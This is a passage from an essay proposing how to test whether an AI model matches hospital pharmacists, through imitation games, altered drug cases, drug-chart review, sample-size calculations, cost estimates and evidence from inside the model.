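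Published comparisons often omit such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of models that take both images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. The report on the pharmacy test should include the same information.

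### Choosing the judges

The judges would be 45 practising pharmacists from other hospitals. Before the games, each candidate judge would read 20 pairs of answers, one from a pharmacist and one from a reader, and would have to pick out the pharmacist's answer in at least 14. Someone who guessed would pass 6% of the time, and someone who was right three times in four on average would pass 79% of the time. The examiner should fix this rule in advance, since removing judges after seeing how they did against the model would bias the result.

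A recent extension of the Turing test helps explain why the judges' skill matters so much. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, apply the test to any two systems that can exchange messages. System A passes against system B if a copy of B cannot reliably tell another copy of B from A imitating B. If p is the probability that the judge is right, A passes when

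p ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is the advantage over guessing that the examiner is prepared to tolerate. The pharmacy games have the same structure, with pharmacists as both the judges and the people to imitate. If no verdicts are undecided, the identification ratio is 2p − 1, so an ε of 0.1 corresponds to a ratio of 0.2.

Mitropolsky and colleagues tried this with nine language models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude was right 40% of the time after one exchange and 90% of the time after three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, rarely caught Gemini however long they talked, so a longer conversation helps only a judge who knows what to ask. GPT-5.4 was the most successful imitator (91%) but was right only 55% of the time as a judge, which shows that skill at imitation doesn't guarantee skill at judging.

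The overall scores ranked the models in roughly the same order as standard benchmarks did, which Mitropolsky and colleagues take as a sign that imitation games can measure capability. The evidence is suggestive, but the study tested just nine models, and its judges relied heavily on style. Only about 7% of the conversations included questions about substantive topics such as science or logic without also probing the player's identity or manner.

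### What the judges ask

In each game, the judge would ask three questions of their own and then two from a standard set. The judge's own questions allow follow-ups, which the street-crossing experiment lacked. The standard questions make players comparable, and other judges can later mark those answers one at a time.

The rules would forbid questions about who the players are and tricks such as telling a player to ignore its instructions. When Mitropolsky and colleagues banned questions about identity and style, most of their results held, but some changed, particularly when Claude was the judge. The examiner also shouldn't tell the judges that some players are machines, because the judges may then treat a good knowledge of pharmacy as a sign that a player is a machine.

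Local knowledge can distort the result too. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of a system whose copies all know a password. An imitator that has never encountered the system fails when the judge asks for the password, however capable it is. The equivalent in a hospital might be the staff's nickname for a ward. Giving all players a two-page description of an imaginary hospital, and limiting local questions to what the description contains, would largely remove this problem.

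After deciding who the pharmacist is, the judge would mark every answer as correct, wrong but harmless, or potentially harmful. The test needs both judgments because a player can seem unlike a pharmacist and still answer correctly.

### Altered and unpublished cases

Half of the standard questions would use new or altered cases to reduce the facsimile problem, which is the difficulty of telling reasoning from patterns repeated from the training text. For example, the antibiotic clarithromycin can strengthen the effect of warfarin, a blood thinner, and cause bleeding. Textbooks warn about this combination. In an altered case, warfarin would appear on an old medication list, but a later note would record that the patient stopped taking it a year ago, so the standard warning would be wrong. In a disguised case, the patient would take both drugs, but they would appear under brand names on different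 pages of the record.

Each altered question should be paired with its unaltered version, and people should answer both. Normand and colleagues describe earlier research that replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the above". The accuracy of leading models dropped sharply, in one case from 85% to 60%. People may also find it harder to reject every option than to recognise the right one, so the examiner needs their scores for comparison.

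New guidelines are another source of unfamiliar cases. *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a test of ChatGPT and Gemini on 2025 guidelines about how long patients should stop taking blood thinners before a regional anaesthetic. ChatGPT agreed with the guidelines 64% of the time and Gemini 62%. A model that had never seen the guidelines might fail only because it lacked that information. To test judgement, the examiner should give every model the text of the guidelines and ask it to apply them to a difficult case.

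### Hiding style and length

Judges may reward an answer for being long. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), language models compared summaries of news articles and chose the longer one in about 74% of the pairs they decided. The difference in length was only 13 or 14 words on average. *WorldPM* (2025) found that length influenced preferences more than formatting did.

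Asking every player for 80 to 120 words would be fairer than matching the model's answers to the length of the human's, as the Finnish researchers did. A program would remove headings, bullet points and bold type, and hold back both replies until the slower player had finished.

The examiner can also check whether length still influences the judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes two comparisons that test this. In one, a judge compares an answer with a padded version that adds no information. In the other, the judge compares a complete answer with one that has been cut short. A judge who cares about quality should prefer the complete answer but not the padded one. Three language models preferred the longer answer in both comparisons, while Claude slightly preferred the unpadded answer and almost always chose the complete one. Human judges could do a few of these comparisons during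 the screening.

Rewriting all the answers in one style would hide more, but it could also change what they mean. It might remove a pharmacist's hesitation over a dose or a model's misplaced confidence. The way practitioners talk is also part of interactional expertise. For the games, it seems better to leave the wording alone. For the separate marking of standard answers, an editor could make the style uniform if each answer's original author confirmed that its meaning had not changed.

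### The drug charts

In the last part of the test, instead of talking, the players would review drug charts, list the problems and propose changes. Half of the 200 charts would contain problems. Twenty pharmacists of varying seniority would review 40 charts each, so that four pharmacists saw each chart. The immersed players and readers would also review some, and the model would review all 200.

A hospital's own records can't supply the right answers. Normand and colleagues found that medication changes followed 30.8% of reviews that recorded a problem and 30.2% of those that didn't. They relied instead on an experienced clinician, who saw the model's output while grading it and may have been influenced by it. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* by having two experienced pharmacists assess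 every prescription without seeing any of the results, and a more senior one settle their disagreements. The answer key for the drug charts should be made in the same way.

It is essential to include charts without problems, to show whether a model raises false alarms. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, gave five models 100 prescriptions with 270 known problems. The models found between 45% and 70% of them. False alarms did not count against the main score, so a model could have raised its score by listing every conceivable problem. But an answer earned credit only if it identified the problem and gave the correct reason for it, which is a rule worth copying.

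The result may well favour the model. In Liu and colleagues' study, two junior pharmacists working without help caught 34 of 62 inappropriate prescriptions and correctly approved 142 of 151 appropriate ones. The model, with access to the drugs' package inserts, caught all 62 and approved 136 of the appropriate ones. These results give a d′ of about 1.7 for the pharmacists and 3.7 for the model, with the usual correction for a perfect score. However, none of the prescriptions contained a clinically significant drug interaction, and most of the errors were drugs that did not suit the diagnosis. The new charts should cover every kind of problem the claim includes.

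Evaluators should compare a model's scores with those of pharmacists, not with a perfect score. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) planted 91 errors in 40 complex hospital cases, and pharmacists working alone found 46% of them. A pass mark of 90% would have failed these pharmacists, even though their competence defines the standard.

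A test should count harmful mistakes separately. The two models tested on the blood-thinner guidelines had almost the same overall agreement, but ChatGPT recommended too short a wait in 20% of its answers and never recommended one that was too long. Gemini recommended too short a wait in 12% of its answers and too long a wait in 22%. Stopping the drug too late can cause serious bleeding, so a single score would have hidden an important difference.

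### How many games are enough

Suppose the examiner wants to detect an identification ratio of 0.2. Each game scores +1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an undecided one. If judges are guessing and leave a share u of games undecided, these scores have a variance of 1 − u. The number of independent games needed to detect a ratio r is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − u) / r²

where 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, 3 of 36 final verdicts were undecided, so u was about 0.083. This gives

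n = 7.84 × 0.917 / 0.04 ≈ 180

games. A ratio of 0.4 would need only 45, and a ratio of 0.1 would need about 720.

The same 180 games can also support a claim that the model passes. The examiner should require the whole 95% interval for the ratio to lie below 0.2, rather than accept any result that does not differ significantly from 0. If the judges really can't tell the model from a pharmacist, 180 games give an 80% chance of meeting this requirement.

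The proposed 270 games are not all independent, because each judge plays six of them against the model. If two games with the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, from 180 to 270. Reusing players has a similar effect. In the street-crossing experiment, verdicts of "genuine" varied more from one description to another (a variance of 0.15) than from one judge to another (0.06). An examiner with money to spare should therefore add players before judges.

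Comparing the model with the immersed players is harder because both ratios are uncertain. With 270 games each, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 0.28, but it could not show that the model talks exactly as well as the players do.

For the standard questions, the judges would see one answer at a time, and the examiner would calculate d′ from how often they accepted the pharmacists' answers and how often they accepted the model's. With about 400 independent judgements for each source, the examiner could measure a d′ near 0 to within 0.17. A ratio of 0.2 with no undecided verdicts corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36, and the blind judges' d′ of 0.94 against sighted pretenders corresponds to a ratio of about 0.49.

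The drug charts give less precise results. If the model is right on 80 of the 100 charts that contain problems, the 95% interval extends about 8 percentage points either side of 80%. Halving that margin would take four times as many charts.

### What each result would mean

| Pattern | What the examiner can conclude |
|---|---|
| Judges cannot pick out the readers | The games were too easy, so the model's success in them means little |
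| Judges can pick out the second pharmacist | Something other than pharmacy is giving players away, and the games need repair |
| The model passes the talk but fails the charts | It is fluent, but nobody should rely on it to review charts |
| The model fails the talk but passes the charts | It can do this task, although it doesn't sound like a pharmacist |
| The model passes the talk and the ordinary charts but fails altered cases much more often than pharmacists do | It probably depends on familiar cases, so the claim should cover routine patients only |
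| The model passes everything | The original claim is well supported for similar patients and records |
| The model fails everything | It may lack the ability, or the format may have got in its way, so the examiner should try another format before deciding |

The immersed players' results help to interpret the third pattern. If they also pass the conversation test but fail the chart review, the model's results resemble those of someone with interactional expertise. If they pass both, reviewing charts may require less practical experience than pharmacists suppose, and the test has not separated talking about the job from doing it. The examiner would then need a task that depends more on having done the job.

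### Cost, ageing and unfair standards

At half an hour per game, the shortest time in Finland, the whole test would take between 800 and 900 hours of pharmacists' time. At an assumed £40 an hour, that would cost about £34,000, not including paying the other players or writing the cases. An examiner who only needs to know whether a model can review charts could test it on the charts first and skip the games if it fails. The games are worth the money when people will rely on the model's advice in conversation, or when the examiner wants to know how far its fluency might mislead people.

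Tests also become less useful over time, because models may learn from published cases and guidelines change. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private and checking for signs that a model has seen the others. The pharmacy cases should stay private and be retired after a few uses. Keeping them private makes them harder for outsiders to check, but an independent body could hold the cases and let critics inspect them under an agreement not to publish. As long as the guidelines stayed the same, the examiner could test a new model by reusing the human results and playing only the 270 games against that model.

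*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that tests designed for people are the wrong tests for machines. This objection is strong against licensing exams, which rely on the assumption that a candidate who knows the answers also has the skills that usually accompany them. It also applies to the games, where the goal is to sound like a pharmacist. It is much weaker against the charts, because a dangerous dose is just as dangerous when a model overlooks it as when a person does.

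The test should still allow for unusual ways of getting the right answer. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can work step by step. The examiner should let the model reason at whatever length its users would allow, and score the recommendation without requiring a pharmacist's usual order of checks. If the model's reason differs from the one in the answer key, the senior pharmacists should decide whether it is valid, without knowing who gave it.

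### Evidence from inside the model

Even a good set of answers leaves some doubt about how the model produced them, so Millière and Rathkopf recommend studying a network's mechanisms alongside its behaviour. They describe research on small networks trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. One network had developed a general method but still contained memorised sums, which interfered with its answers to new sums until later training removed the memorised ones. Its scores had therefore understated its ability, and researchers could tell why only by examining the network itself.

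Researchers cannot yet give such a complete account of how a large model reviews a drug chart, but they can get more limited evidence from the probabilities it assigns to different words. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study that tested grammar by asking models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, and also by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) similarly found more knowledge of language in models' internal activity than in their answers to questions.

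A pharmacy examiner could give the model two patient charts that differ only in kidney function and compare the probability it assigns to "reduce the dose" for each. If the probability hardly changes, the model's correct advice on one chart probably did not depend on kidney function. This works best when the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the examiner would have to run each chart many times and count how often the model recommends a lower dose. Counting also works for commercial models whose developers do not reveal the probabilities.

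Finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. A researcher may be able to read a patient's kidney function from the network's activity even if that information has no effect on the model's advice. The researcher can get stronger evidence by changing that activity and checking whether the advice changes, but this requires access to the network, and the change may disturb other things.

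A model that contains the right information but leaves it out of its advice is no safer for a hospital than one that lacks it. Evidence from inside the model should therefore not turn a failure on the charts into a pass, though it can suggest whether a different format or more time to reason might help. It can also cast doubt on a pass. If the model's advice turned out to depend on recognising a published case, the examiner would need to write new charts and test it again.
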